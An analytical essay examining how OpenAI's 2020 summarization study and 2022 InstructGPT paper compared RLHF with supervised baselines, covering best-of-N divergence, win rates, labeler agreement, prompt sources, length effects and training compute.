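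Stiennon and colleagues thought a fair test would be too expensive. They would have had to spend about as much labeler time on high-quality demonstrations as they had on comparisons, and fine-tune a model on those demonstrations. The comparisons had already taken thousands of labeler hours and much of the researchers' own time.

Suppose, for illustration, that the labeling took 3,000 hours and that a labeler needs ten minutes to read a post and write a careful summary. In the same time, labelers could have written 18,000 demonstrations, more than the number of prompts OpenAI later used for the supervised stage of InstructGPT. These would have been fewer than the Reddit TL;DRs but much better, and they would have followed the same definition of a good summary that the judges applied. The 2020 results can't show how well a supervised model trained on them would have done. It could plausibly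 have closed a large part of the gap with the RLHF model, but it might still have lost, since imitation gives a model no direct way to learn which of its own mistakes matter.

A cheaper test would have been to add the labelers' annotations to the TL;DR data in some way and continue with ordinary supervised learning, as nostalgebraist suggested. For example, OpenAI could have fine-tuned a model on only the summaries that labelers preferred. This would have required no new labels, so the cost of labor doesn't explain why the 2020 paper doesn't include it. It would have shown how much of the gain came from having the labelers' judgments, rather than from using them to train a reward model.

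The researchers respond to the missing baseline by arguing that reward modeling should scale better to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a very long time to produce. This is plausible, since many people can tell a good proof or essay from a bad one without being able to write a good one themselves. But the experiment didn't test such a task. Almost anyone can summarize a Reddit post in two sentences, so the argument for avoiding demonstrations is weak here because they are easy to produce.

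Judging also gets harder. In its account of the project, OpenAI discusses questions whose answers would take a person a lot of research to check, and proposes giving evaluators tools to help. Comparisons therefore have their clearest advantage on tasks where writing is hard but judging is still fairly easy.

OpenAI also argues that feedback is more cost-effective than scaling up, because small models trained on feedback can beat much larger supervised ones. This holds for someone choosing between more feedback and a bigger model, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to pay labelers to compare summaries or to write them.

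### Was reinforcement learning needed?

Even if comparisons were the right data to collect, PPO may not have been the best way to use them. Stiennon and colleagues could test this with best-of-*N*, which uses the same reward model to choose among *N* summaries from the supervised model, without reinforcement learning.

Picking the best of several outputs still changes which outputs appear, so best-of-N has a KL divergence from the supervised model just as a PPO model does. To calculate it, rank all the summaries that the supervised model might write for a post by their reward. Let *u* be the fraction of the model's draws that score no higher than a particular summary, so that a summary at the 90th percentile has *u* = 0.9. For a single random draw, every value of *u* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which means a probability density of 1 throughout. For the best of *N* draws, the density is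 *Nu*^(*N*−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With *N* = 64, log 64 is 4.16 and 63/64 is 0.98, so the divergence is about 3.2.

The formula assumes that the model almost never writes the same summary twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that in general it gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula's value keeps growing with the number of samples. The formula should be very accurate for summaries, because even a model that gave each token a probability of one half would produce any particular 30-token summary only about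 once in a billion draws.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that, when the reward model is the judge, best-of-*N* can win at most *N*/(*N*+1) of comparisons against a single draw from the original model. All *N*+1 draws come from the same model, so the single draw has a 1/(*N*+1) chance of scoring highest. For *N* = 64, the limit is 98.5%. People will prefer the best-of-*N* output less consistently than the reward model does, because the reward model often mispredicts their preferences.

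Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N and PPO produced summaries of similar quality at the same reward, but PPO moved much further from the supervised model. The final PPO models had divergences of 14 at 6.7B and 18 at 1.3B, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64. Best-of-N would need to draw more than three million summaries per post to reach a divergence of 14.

PPO's greater divergence lowers its score on its own training objective, which includes a KL penalty. When the two methods earn the same reward, best-of-N therefore scores higher on that objective. Beirami and colleagues report that later studies also found best-of-N matching or exceeding reinforcement learning at a given divergence. A small divergence also makes it more likely that the model has kept its other abilities, though this matters less for a model that only writes summaries.

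OpenAI's own data give some support to nostalgebraist's suspicion about reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement seems to come from having a reward model that can identify better summaries, and PPO is one way to get the language model to produce them. PPO can reach higher rewards than sampling a practical number of summaries would, but the over-optimization results show that higher rewards are only sometimes an advantage.

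The choice of score matters much more. Another of the paper's reviewers pointed out that human feedback would be unnecessary if training on ROUGE worked equally well. The published paper includes a version of this test using best-of-N. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE instead of the reward model's score, human preference peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level. Generating many summaries and selecting by any reasonable measure was therefore not enough, because the selection had to follow what people liked.

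PPO's advantage over best-of-N is that it takes less compute to use after training. Best-of-64 generates and scores 64 summaries for every post, whereas a PPO model generates one and no longer needs the reward model. But training the 6.7B model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, and PPO training typically keeps three or four models in memory at once. Training can also be difficult; nostalgebraist mentions that the writer Gwern Branwen had tried OpenAI's approach and found the reinforcement learning frustrating and unstable.

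PPO sampled a million summaries during training, and best-of-64 would sample as many to summarize just 15,625 posts. Updating the model's parameters also takes a lot of compute, but PPO would probably still use less in total for a service that summarized millions of posts. For a few thousand posts, best-of-64 would use less.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on the outputs that best-of-N selects, which avoids repeated sampling when the model is used and requires no reinforcement learning. Meta later did this for its Llama 2 models.

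## What was compared when a 1.3B model beat 175B GPT-3?

The 175B GPT-3 that a 1.3B InstructGPT model beat in 2022 was the untuned base model, and in the main comparison it received each user's prompt with nothing added. Ouyang and colleagues also tested stronger baselines, but the headline result refers to the comparison with the base model.

### How the evaluation worked

Customers of OpenAI's API had typed the test prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, while using an earlier InstructGPT fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The researchers split the data by customer, so no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. The test set had 3,196 prompts, an average of fewer than two per customer, and half of them were no longer than 49 tokens.

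In a sample of customer prompts from the same source, 46% asked for new text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% asked a general question and 11% asked for ideas. Classification, which is common in academic language benchmarks, accounted for less than 4%.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the labeling. It chose them with a screening test that measured how often they agreed with the researchers about which outputs were better and which contained sensitive content, and how well they answered sensitive prompts.

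For each prompt, a labeler read the outputs one at a time, rated each from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it was an attempt at the right task and whether it contained made-up facts. The labeler then ranked all the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. The labelers hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

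For these final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, though helpfulness had come first when they labeled the training data. In borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task. That standard is sensible for a commercial product, but it judges outputs as an assistant's, and GPT-3 had not been trained to be an assistant.

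The researchers tested five kinds of model, each at 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters:

| Model | Training after the base model | Text it received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | the customer's prompt |
| Prompted GPT-3 | none | a fixed prefix, then the customer's prompt |
| SFT | demonstrations | the customer's prompt |
| PPO | demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | the customer's prompt |
| PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) | as for PPO, with pretraining text mixed in | the customer's prompt |

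Each model's score was its win rate against the 175B SFT model, which the researchers chose because it performed near the middle of the group. If the baseline had been very weak, nearly every model would have beaten it almost every time, and the better models would have been hard to tell apart.

### An opponent that continues the prompt

One of the paper's sample prompts, written by a labeler, defines "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses the word. The 175B GPT-3 responded with three new definitions, each followed by the same request, and never wrote the sentence. The 175B InstructGPT wrote a slightly long-winded sentence about a woman called Lori who moves to a new city and stumbles on the perfect job.

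GPT-3's output is a good continuation of a vocabulary worksheet. A labeler asked to pick the more helpful answer will choose Lori, but that choice shows little about how well either model understands the word.

The serendipity prompt is one of five that the researchers picked from a set of 15 to show a range of tasks. They didn't pick among the outputs. GPT-3 continued the text instead of doing the task in three of the five cases. Asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, it supplied the recipe's missing last step, with the oven temperature and baking time. Asked for two bullet points about a news article on unemployment, it wrote more of the article. (The 175B InstructGPT also began its shopping list by finishing the recipe, but then it listed the ingredients.)

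In the other two cases, GPT-3 did attempt the task. It answered three questions about an article on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and got one wrong. The second question asked for Ginsburg's last statement, which GPT-3 quoted exactly and InstructGPT paraphrased.

Five examples are too few to show how often GPT-3 failed in this way across the whole test set. Another of the paper's examples shows that such a failure doesn't always mean GPT-3 lacked the ability to answer. The prompt contained a short program and a question about what one of the program's lists was for. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as if it were writing an exam, but the researchers note that it answers the question about half the time on repeated tries.

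OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. On this view, the headline comparison is partly between a model that treats a prompt as a request and a much larger model that often doesn't.

### What the chart shows

The headline result comes from a chart near the start of the paper, which shows each model's win rate against the 175B SFT model. The points aren't labeled with numbers, so the chart is better evidence for the order of the models than for the exact differences in their win rates.

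Plain GPT-3 scores lowest. Adding the prefix helps noticeably, and supervised fine-tuning helps more. The 175B SFT model is at 50% by definition because it is the baseline for the comparisons, and the 6B and 1.3B SFT models score below it. PPO and PPO-ptx score highest and about the same, so mixing in pretraining text had little effect on labelers' preferences. Larger models generally do better than smaller ones with the same training.

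The 1.3B InstructGPT scores well above the 175B GPT-3, which is the result given in the paper's abstract. Ouyang and colleagues report that this still holds when GPT-3 has the prefix.

In the chart, the 1.3B and 6B SFT models, which were trained only to imitate demonstrations, also appear to score above the plain 175B GPT-3. If so, reinforcement learning increased the margin, but OpenAI could have announced a win for a model a hundredth the size of GPT-3 without it.

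The 1.3B InstructGPT is the 1.3B GPT-3 trained on OpenAI's human data, while the 175B GPT-3 is about 135 times larger. Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's outputs, so on these prompts the human data helped more than the extra size. Ouyang and colleagues draw this conclusion and credit RLHF. Their reasoning is sound if "RLHF" means the whole procedure, including the demonstrations.

An outside test found a similar pattern on a narrower task. *I2D2* (2022) measured how often three models from OpenAI's API wrote valid generic statements, which are general claims about everyday things. The large untuned model, davinci, scored 53.3%, a much smaller instruction-tuned model scored 60.6%, and an instruction-tuned version of davinci scored 81.9%. These were API products and not necessarily the models in the InstructGPT paper. The small tuned model beat the large untuned one by about 7 points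 but trailed the large tuned one by 21, so size still made a large difference when both models were instruction-tuned.

### The 85% and 71% results belong to the 175B model

The paper gives no percentage for the 1.3B InstructGPT against the 175B GPT-3. The figures that people usually quote come from comparisons in which both models had 175B parameters:

| Model | Opponent | How often labelers preferred the model |
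|---|---|---|
| 175B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| 175B InstructGPT | prompted 175B GPT-3 | 71 ± 4% |
| 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 | more often than not; no figure given |
| 1.3B InstructGPT | prompted 175B GPT-3 | more often than not; no figure given |

Later summaries often mix these up. *How InstructGPT is trained* (2025) attributes the 85% to the 1.3B model, as do online paper notes titled *InstructGPT*, which report it as "85% vs 15%". A course page, *Instruction-Following as Alignment Signal*, says the small model won about 70% of the time, but the section of the InstructGPT paper it cites contains no such number. The 70% may be a garbled version of the 71%. The survey *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024) makes a different mistake, giving the small model 13 billion parameters instead of 1.3 billion.

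The 1.3B model's true win rate against 175B GPT-3 is probably between 50% and 85%. It has to be above 50% if labelers preferred the small model overall, and it should be below the 175B InstructGPT's 85% because that was the better of the two InstructGPT models. At 55%, the small model and GPT-3 would be roughly matched, while at 80% labelers would strongly favor the small model. The chart suggests a comfortable win, but it measures both models against a third one, and win rates inferred this way are only rough.

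The 85% result is about as one-sided as these judgments get. Two labelers comparing the same pair of outputs agreed only 73% of the time. By the same simplified reasoning as for the 2020 judges, a model that always wrote the better answer would win only about 84% of the votes. So choosing between InstructGPT and plain GPT-3 must have been easier than the average comparison, which makes sense if many of GPT-3's outputs weren't answers.

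The margins of error are 95% confidence intervals. If the judgments were independent, margins of this size would come from roughly 500 comparisons each. That's plenty to establish that the 175B InstructGPT was better than both versions of GPT-3. The margins cover only chance variation, though, and would be just as narrow if the prompts or the judges favored one side.

### How GPT-3 got its prefix

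Prompted GPT-3 is the fairer baseline, because experienced GPT-3 users arranged their prompts so that the natural continuation was what they wanted, rather than just typing a request. The prefix was meant to do this for every prompt by putting GPT-3 into what OpenAI calls an "instruction-following mode".

Two of the paper's authors competed to find a prefix to put before GPT-3's prompts. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted his two best prefixes. The researchers tried all four on a separate set of prompts and kept the one whose outputs got the highest average score from the reward model.

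Using the reward model to choose the prefix helped GPT-3, since the reward model predicts what the labelers like and the labelers were the judges. But the prefix took only two person-hours to find, while InstructGPT drew on the work of 40 contractors, and the same prefix was used for stories, classification and customer-service chats. A developer who wanted GPT-3 to do one specific task could have written a prompt for it, with worked examples, and would probably have gotten better results.

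Pasting a good paragraph in front of the prompt closed about half of the gap in labeler preference between the 175B InstructGPT and its base model, GPT-3, measured in log-odds. Allowing for the margins of error, it closed somewhere between 35% and 60% of the gap.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with written instructions, FLAN and T0, using about 900,000 examples from each. Labelers rated the resulting models about the same as GPT-3 with the prefix and below the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 demonstrations. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

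The researchers say this is because public datasets favor tasks that are easy to grade automatically, like classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. That seems right, and it applies to InstructGPT's other wins too, because OpenAI trained and tested InstructGPT on the same kind of prompt. This is a good way to build a product for those customers, but the same margins might not hold for other users.

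Plain GPT-3 is still a legitimate baseline, because many people did type requests straight into it, and a model that doesn't need careful prompting is more useful to them. The 85% fairly measures what those users gained. For users who already knew how to write prompts, the 71% is a better estimate, though it may still be too high.

### Prompts written for GPT-3

The test prompts came from people using an early version of InstructGPT, so they tended to be written as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues recognized that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and repeated the evaluation with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3.

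The paper's examples of these prompts include a numbered list of baby names with the third entry left blank, the first lines of a story, and a half-finished outline of an essay about the mathematician John von Neumann. The right response to each is to continue the text. The researchers left prompted GPT-3 out of this test because customers had already designed the prompts to suit GPT-3.

The results didn't change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than before. This rules out the simplest reason to discount InstructGPT's win, that GPT-3 lost only because it continued instructions as if they were worksheets. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT on prompts where continuing the text should have worked well for GPT-3. One plausible reason is that a base model often keeps going after it should stop. In another of the paper's samples, GPT-3 answered a question about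 why stress causes a lump in the chest with what reads like a long web article, including section headings and a list of causes.

The check has limits. InstructGPT's training had already covered this continuation style, which made up about 16% of the prompts used to train its reward model. The labelers also had to guess what the customer wanted, and they judged the outputs by what they would want from a customer assistant. Someone who gives GPT-3 the opening of a story may want a strange or surprising continuation, and a labeler applying that standard might reasonably mark it down.

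The customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people to the API from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so the users were disproportionately those employees' contacts. The two sets of test prompts reflect two ways these early users wrote, and other people might have asked for different things.

### Labelers who supplied no training data

nostalgebraist's complaint about the 2020 paper was that the judges had also taught the model what they liked. The 2022 evaluation had the same problem, and this time OpenAI tested for it. It hired a second group of labelers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They came from the same two companies, but OpenAI didn't put them through the screening test.

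The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original 40, and all sizes of InstructGPT still beat the GPT-3 baselines by a wide margin. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the quirks of the original labelers. The new labelers also agreed with one another slightly more often than the original ones did, 77% of the time compared with 73%.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers divided their original labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested how well it predicted those of the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group only slightly less often, at 69.6%. Labelers agreed with one another almost exactly 72.4% of the time too, so the reward model predicted a labeler's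 choice about as well as a second labeler would have.

These tests resolve the narrow version of nostalgebraist's objection but not a broader one. OpenAI's researchers decided what a good answer was, wrote it into the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. New contractors from the same companies who apply that standard will tend to reach the same verdicts, which shows that people can learn it but not that customers share it. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and about three-quarters of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey were under 35. The customers who wrote the prompts could have said most directly whether the small model's answers were better, but the evaluation did not include their judgments.

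## How much did reinforcement learning add to supervised fine-tuning in InstructGPT?

Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to the 175B SFT model's 73.4% of the time. This is the paper's closest measure of what reinforcement learning added, because both models started from the same GPT-3 and learned from the labelers' demonstrations. The better-known 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 also includes the effect of the demonstrations.

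Ouyang and colleagues report a margin of error of ±2 points, which would require about 1,900 independent judgments. The win rate is 1.02 in log-odds, with a range of 0.92 to 1.12.

Disagreement among labelers probably hides part of the gain. Suppose again that one answer in every pair is truly better and that each labeler spots it 84% of the time. If *s* is the share of prompts on which InstructGPT's answer is better, its win rate *w* is then

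$$w = 0.84\,s + 0.16\,(1-s)$$

A win rate of 73.4% gives an *s* of about five prompts in six, which is probably too high because some disagreements are differences of taste.

A win rate also measures only how often people prefer an answer, so a preference for slightly better phrasing counts as much as a preference for a right answer over a wrong one. The labelers' 1-to-7 ratings could show how much better the answers were. OpenAI describes InstructGPT's ratings as "much higher" than the supervised models', but published them only as charts.

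### Was it more than half of the total gain?

Dividing InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 into a supervised part and a reinforcement learning part requires assuming that log-odds add across comparisons. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 is 1.73 in log-odds, and it beat the SFT model by 1.02. That would leave about 0.7 for the step from GPT-3 to SFT. Reinforcement learning would then have supplied 59% of the gain, and the SFT model would beat GPT-3 in about 67% of comparisons.

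This works only if log-odds can be added across comparisons. FLAN and T0, the two models tuned on public task collections, provide a check because each was compared with both the SFT model and InstructGPT.

OpenAI gave the models trained on T0 and FLAN a fair chance. The researchers cut the T0 dataset from 96 million examples to about a million, to match FLAN's 1.2 million. They tried different learning rates and kept the version of each model whose answers the reward model scored highest. The FLAN model's score stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, so longer training probably wouldn't have helped.

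FLAN won 29.8% of its comparisons with the SFT model, so the SFT model's advantage over FLAN was 0.86 in log-odds. Adding InstructGPT's advantage over the SFT model gives about 1.9, which corresponds to an 87% win rate for InstructGPT against FLAN. The same calculation for T0 gives 88%.

| Opponent | Its win rate against the 175B SFT model | Predicted win rate for InstructGPT against it | Measured win rate |
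|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 29.8 ± 2% | 87% | 78 ± 4% |
| T0 | 26.8 ± 2% | 88% | 79 ± 4% |

InstructGPT won both comparisons easily, but in log-odds its advantage was about a third smaller than predicted.

The SFT model did better than prompted GPT-3, which labelers rated about level with FLAN and T0. Yet InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, slightly less often than it beat the SFT model. If log-odds added up, prompted GPT-3 would win about 53% of comparisons with the SFT model.

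### Why the log-odds don't add up

Sampling error is too small to explain the mismatch for FLAN and T0. Within the margins of error, the lowest predictions are 85% and 87%, while the highest measured rates are 82% and 83%.

Labeler mistakes are a better explanation. If they cap any win rate at about 84%, the predicted rates of 87% and 88% were impossible. A fairer method is to remove the effect of labeler errors from each win rate with the formula above, add the log-odds, and then put the effect of the errors back. This predicts 81% for FLAN and 82% for T0, both within the margins of error of the observed win rates.

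Ties could have a similar effect. OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark a tie when two outputs seemed about equally good. If a fifth of comparisons ended in ties, and each tie counted as half a win for both models, the prediction for FLAN would fall from 87% to 84% even with perfect judges. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the number of ties or how they counted them.

Labeler errors don't explain the result for prompted GPT-3, though. If prompted GPT-3 was really level with FLAN, InstructGPT should have beaten it about 81% of the time even after allowing for errors, but the measured rate was 71 ± 4%. Labelers' preferences may not have been transitive. They can prefer one model to a second for its detail, and the second to a third for sticking to the task, but those advantages needn't add up when the first is compared with the third.

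Length may have played this role. Half of the demonstrations for labeler-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, so the SFT model had mostly learned to be brief. Labelers could have preferred InstructGPT to it because InstructGPT's answers were fuller. InstructGPT would not have had this advantage over prompted GPT-3, which had not been trained to be brief. This is a guess, but if it's right, part of the 73.4% reflects a weakness of this particular SFT model.

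### A better estimate of the split

The 59% share assumes that the SFT model beat GPT-3 67% of the time, which is an indirect estimate. Results for FLAN and T0 provide a better one. Labelers rated both models above plain GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues report that ratings and preferences largely agreed. T0 won about 27% of the time against the SFT model. If plain GPT-3 did worse than T0, the SFT model beat it more than about 73% of the time.

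A 73% win rate is 1.0 in log-odds, so supervised fine-tuning added at least about as much as reinforcement learning did. It may have added more, because with FLAN and T0 the direct result was only about two-thirds of the sum of the two steps. If the same was true of GPT-3, the SFT model would have beaten it about 83% of the time, and reinforcement learning's share of the gain would fall to about 39%.

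A share of 40% to 50% is therefore more believable than 59%, though this range also rests on rough assumptions. The 73.4% figure doesn't depend on those assumptions, because labelers compared the two models directly.

On these prompts, the choice of demonstrations mattered about as much as reinforcement learning. The SFT model beat T0 by 1.00 in log-odds despite learning from far fewer examples, and InstructGPT beat the SFT model by 1.02.

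### Where the supervised model did as well or better

OpenAI reported that InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time compared with 41%) on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing an article, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. The SFT model's rate was 8%, which OpenAI included in a table in the announcement but not in the paper's abstract or introduction.

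The same table gives InstructGPT 17% rather than 21%, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. On either figure, InstructGPT invented facts more than twice as often as the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning alone had cut GPT-3's rate by four-fifths, and reinforcement learning reversed part of that reduction, leaving InstructGPT's rate at half of GPT-3's.

There are two plausible reasons. Short answers leave less room for made-up information, and when labelers ranked outputs for training, they put helpfulness above truthfulness, so the reward model could have learned that a fuller answer with a mistake is often preferred to a sparse one. In the final evaluation, labelers put truthfulness first and still preferred InstructGPT overall. Closed-domain tasks made up only about 12% of the test prompts, so InstructGPT could do worse on them and make up for it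 on the rest.

The table below compares the models on other measures. The first two rows combine all model sizes, and the rest are for 175B models. "PPO" is the version without pretraining text mixed in.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | not given | 17% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | not given | 90% |
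| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity, no instruction (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
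| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 7 of the 9 points of improvement in appropriateness. The paper's text also reports that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, and attempted the right task more often than GPT-3, but it gives no numbers for the SFT model on either measure.

Reinforcement learning had its largest advantage on TruthfulQA. The benchmark has 817 questions, many of which tend to elicit a popular misconception, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The SFT model gave a true and informative answer 27% of the time, and InstructGPT did so 69% of the time.

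That gap is overstated, however, because language models graded the answers. In their acknowledgments, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the PPO models' gains. When people graded the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was "small but significant", and the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Even on the automatic scores, the 1.3B InstructGPT barely beat the 1.3B SFT model, 29% to 27%.

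The result also depended on the instructions. The researchers repeated the test with a prompt telling the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The 175B SFT model's answers were then true 85% of the time but both true and informative only 21% of the time, so it must mostly have declined to answer. InstructGPT's answers were true less often (61%) but both true and informative more often (32%).

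For toxicity, the models completed sentences from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and an automatic classifier scored the results. The SFT model was less toxic than InstructGPT without an instruction, and about equally toxic when both were told to be respectful. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, so it complied much more fully than the SFT model when told to use offensive language.

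Human judges also found the SFT model the least toxic on this dataset, but they liked its completions least, even less than plain GPT-3's, and thought they followed least naturally from the prompt. The researchers suspected that the model wrote very short or degenerate responses, and a model can get a low toxicity score simply by writing little.

The last three rows in the table show why OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. On these three tests, which included a few worked examples in the prompts, plain PPO scored far below the SFT model, while InstructGPT recovered most or all of the loss. Labelers liked PPO and InstructGPT about equally, so OpenAI would not have found the drop from their preferences alone.

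### What the extra training cost

Reinforcement learning took much more computation than supervised fine-tuning. A petaflop/s-day is the work done by a computer running at a quadrillion operations per second for a day. By this measure, the paper gives the following costs for the 175B models:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
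| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) | 60 | 1.6% |

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 12 times as much compute as its supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Much of that compute went to mixing in pretraining data to preserve abilities that GPT-3 already had. Ouyang and colleagues found that this doubled the training time, so PPO without it would probably have needed about 30 petaflop/s-days, still six times as much as SFT. They also saved compute by using a 6B reward model for every size of InstructGPT. A 175B reward model would have needed far more compute and was less stable to train.

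Running supervised fine-tuning for longer wouldn't have been a good use of the extra compute. The SFT models had already trained on their demonstrations 16 times, and they stopped getting better at predicting unseen demonstrations after the first pass. Later passes still improved human ratings, but the researchers had already chosen 16 by tuning the number of passes. Improving the SFT model further probably would have required more or different demonstrations, and therefore more of labelers' time rather than more compute.

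Reinforcement learning also needed careful tuning. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no KL penalty or with one 100 times the usual size. A penalty coefficient β of about 0.01 to 0.02 gave the best results. For the 1.3B and 6B models without the pretraining mix, every run above a certain learning rate failed. The 60 petaflop/s-days cover one successful 175B model and exclude such experiments. The researchers say that even with experimental runs and data collection included, the total cost was a fraction of GPT-3's.

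*OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), an article for Scale AI, promotes RLHF as a way to get better results "with less data at a lower cost". Scale supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, so it had an interest in the method. The claim is fair if RLHF is compared with pretraining a bigger model, since OpenAI put the whole procedure at under 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute and data. It is wrong about InstructGPT if the comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, because the reinforcement learning stage took 12 times the compute and its reward model needed labelers to rank answers to another 33,000 prompts. For a company that had already paid for GPT-3, this was still a small added expense for answers that labelers preferred about three times out of four.

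## What differed between InstructGPT and its supervised baseline besides the training method?

The 73.4% preference for the 175B InstructGPT over the 175B SFT model doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT also learned from different prompts, many more human judgments and some pretraining text. Most of these differences probably helped InstructGPT, though a few probably helped the SFT model.

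In the 2022 comparison, the same team of labelers wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs and judged the final models, so the SFT model had a real chance to learn what its judges wanted. This makes the worst problem with the 2020 comparison much smaller, since the supervised model there had learned from Reddit users rather than from its judges.

### Where the prompts came from

Ouyang and colleagues used a different set of prompts for each stage of training:

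| | SFT | Reward model | PPO | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by labelers | 11,295 | 6,623 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts from customers | 1,430 | 26,584 | 31,144 | 3,196 |
| Share from customers | 11% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Median prompt length in tokens | 283 | 64 | 62 | 49 |
| Closed-domain tasks | 27% | 19% | not given | 12% |

The prompts for reinforcement learning were the same kind as the test prompts, but the SFT model learned mainly from prompts that labelers had made up. Only about one in nine of its demonstrations answered a prompt submitted to OpenAI's API, though OpenAI's announcement describes the demonstrations as answers to such prompts.

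When the project began, few customers sent instructions to GPT-3, because it didn't follow them well. OpenAI therefore needed labelers to write some before it could train a first model that customers would want to instruct.

Many of the invented prompts were also near-copies. A labeler might write the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" along with ten tweets and their answers. The researchers could turn this into ten training examples, each with nine answered tweets in the prompt and the tenth left for the model to label. The 11,295 prompts therefore contain a smaller number of distinct tasks, which the paper doesn't report. Each of these sentiment examples has a one-word answer, whereas almost half of customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement.

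The customer prompts in the SFT set were also less varied. They came from roughly 870 customers, at an average of 1.65 prompts per customer, while the PPO prompts came from about 5,200 customers.

All of these differences favor InstructGPT, possibly by a lot. The poor results of the FLAN and T0 models suggest how much training on the wrong kind of task can hurt, and the SFT model may have had a milder form of the same problem.

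Part of InstructGPT's advantage comes from the training method itself. PPO doesn't need human-written answers, so the researchers could use any customer prompt they had. But labelers had to rank outputs for the reward model's 33,207 prompts, and they could have written demonstrations for some of those prompts instead.

The test prompts may have given the SFT model a slight advantage. Customers wrote them while trying an earlier model trained only on demonstrations, and they may have stuck to the kinds of requests that such a model handled well.

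### Short demonstrations and no control for length

The SFT model learned to be brief from demonstrations with a median length of 18 tokens (about 14 words) for labeler-written prompts and 39 tokens for customer prompts. Customers may often have wanted longer responses than these.

The paper prints five labeler demonstrations beside the 175B InstructGPT's answers to the same prompts, and four of InstructGPT's answers are longer. Asked for a sentence using "serendipity", the labeler wrote 14 words and InstructGPT wrote 55. For a prompt with a zucchini recipe, the labeler listed nine ingredients without quantities. InstructGPT added quantities, most of which it must have made up, since the recipe gives almost none. A labeler could easily prefer InstructGPT's list as more useful without checking it against the recipe.

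Some demonstrations were careless as well as short. One labeler, summarizing an article on unemployment, wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000, but the article's figure was 866,000.

Ouyang and colleagues report no correction for length, and they don't give the average length of any model's answers. If length explained about a third of the gap, as it did in the 2020 summarization study, InstructGPT's win rate over the SFT model would fall from 73.4% to about 66% for answers of equal length.

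The true effect could be larger or smaller than this. The 2020 summaries were limited to 48 tokens, while InstructGPT's answers could run to about 1,000, so their lengths could differ much more. But the evaluation instructions told labelers that a helpful answer isn't overly long or rambling, so padding shouldn't have helped much. Ouyang and colleagues didn't release the data outsiders would need to determine the size of the effect.

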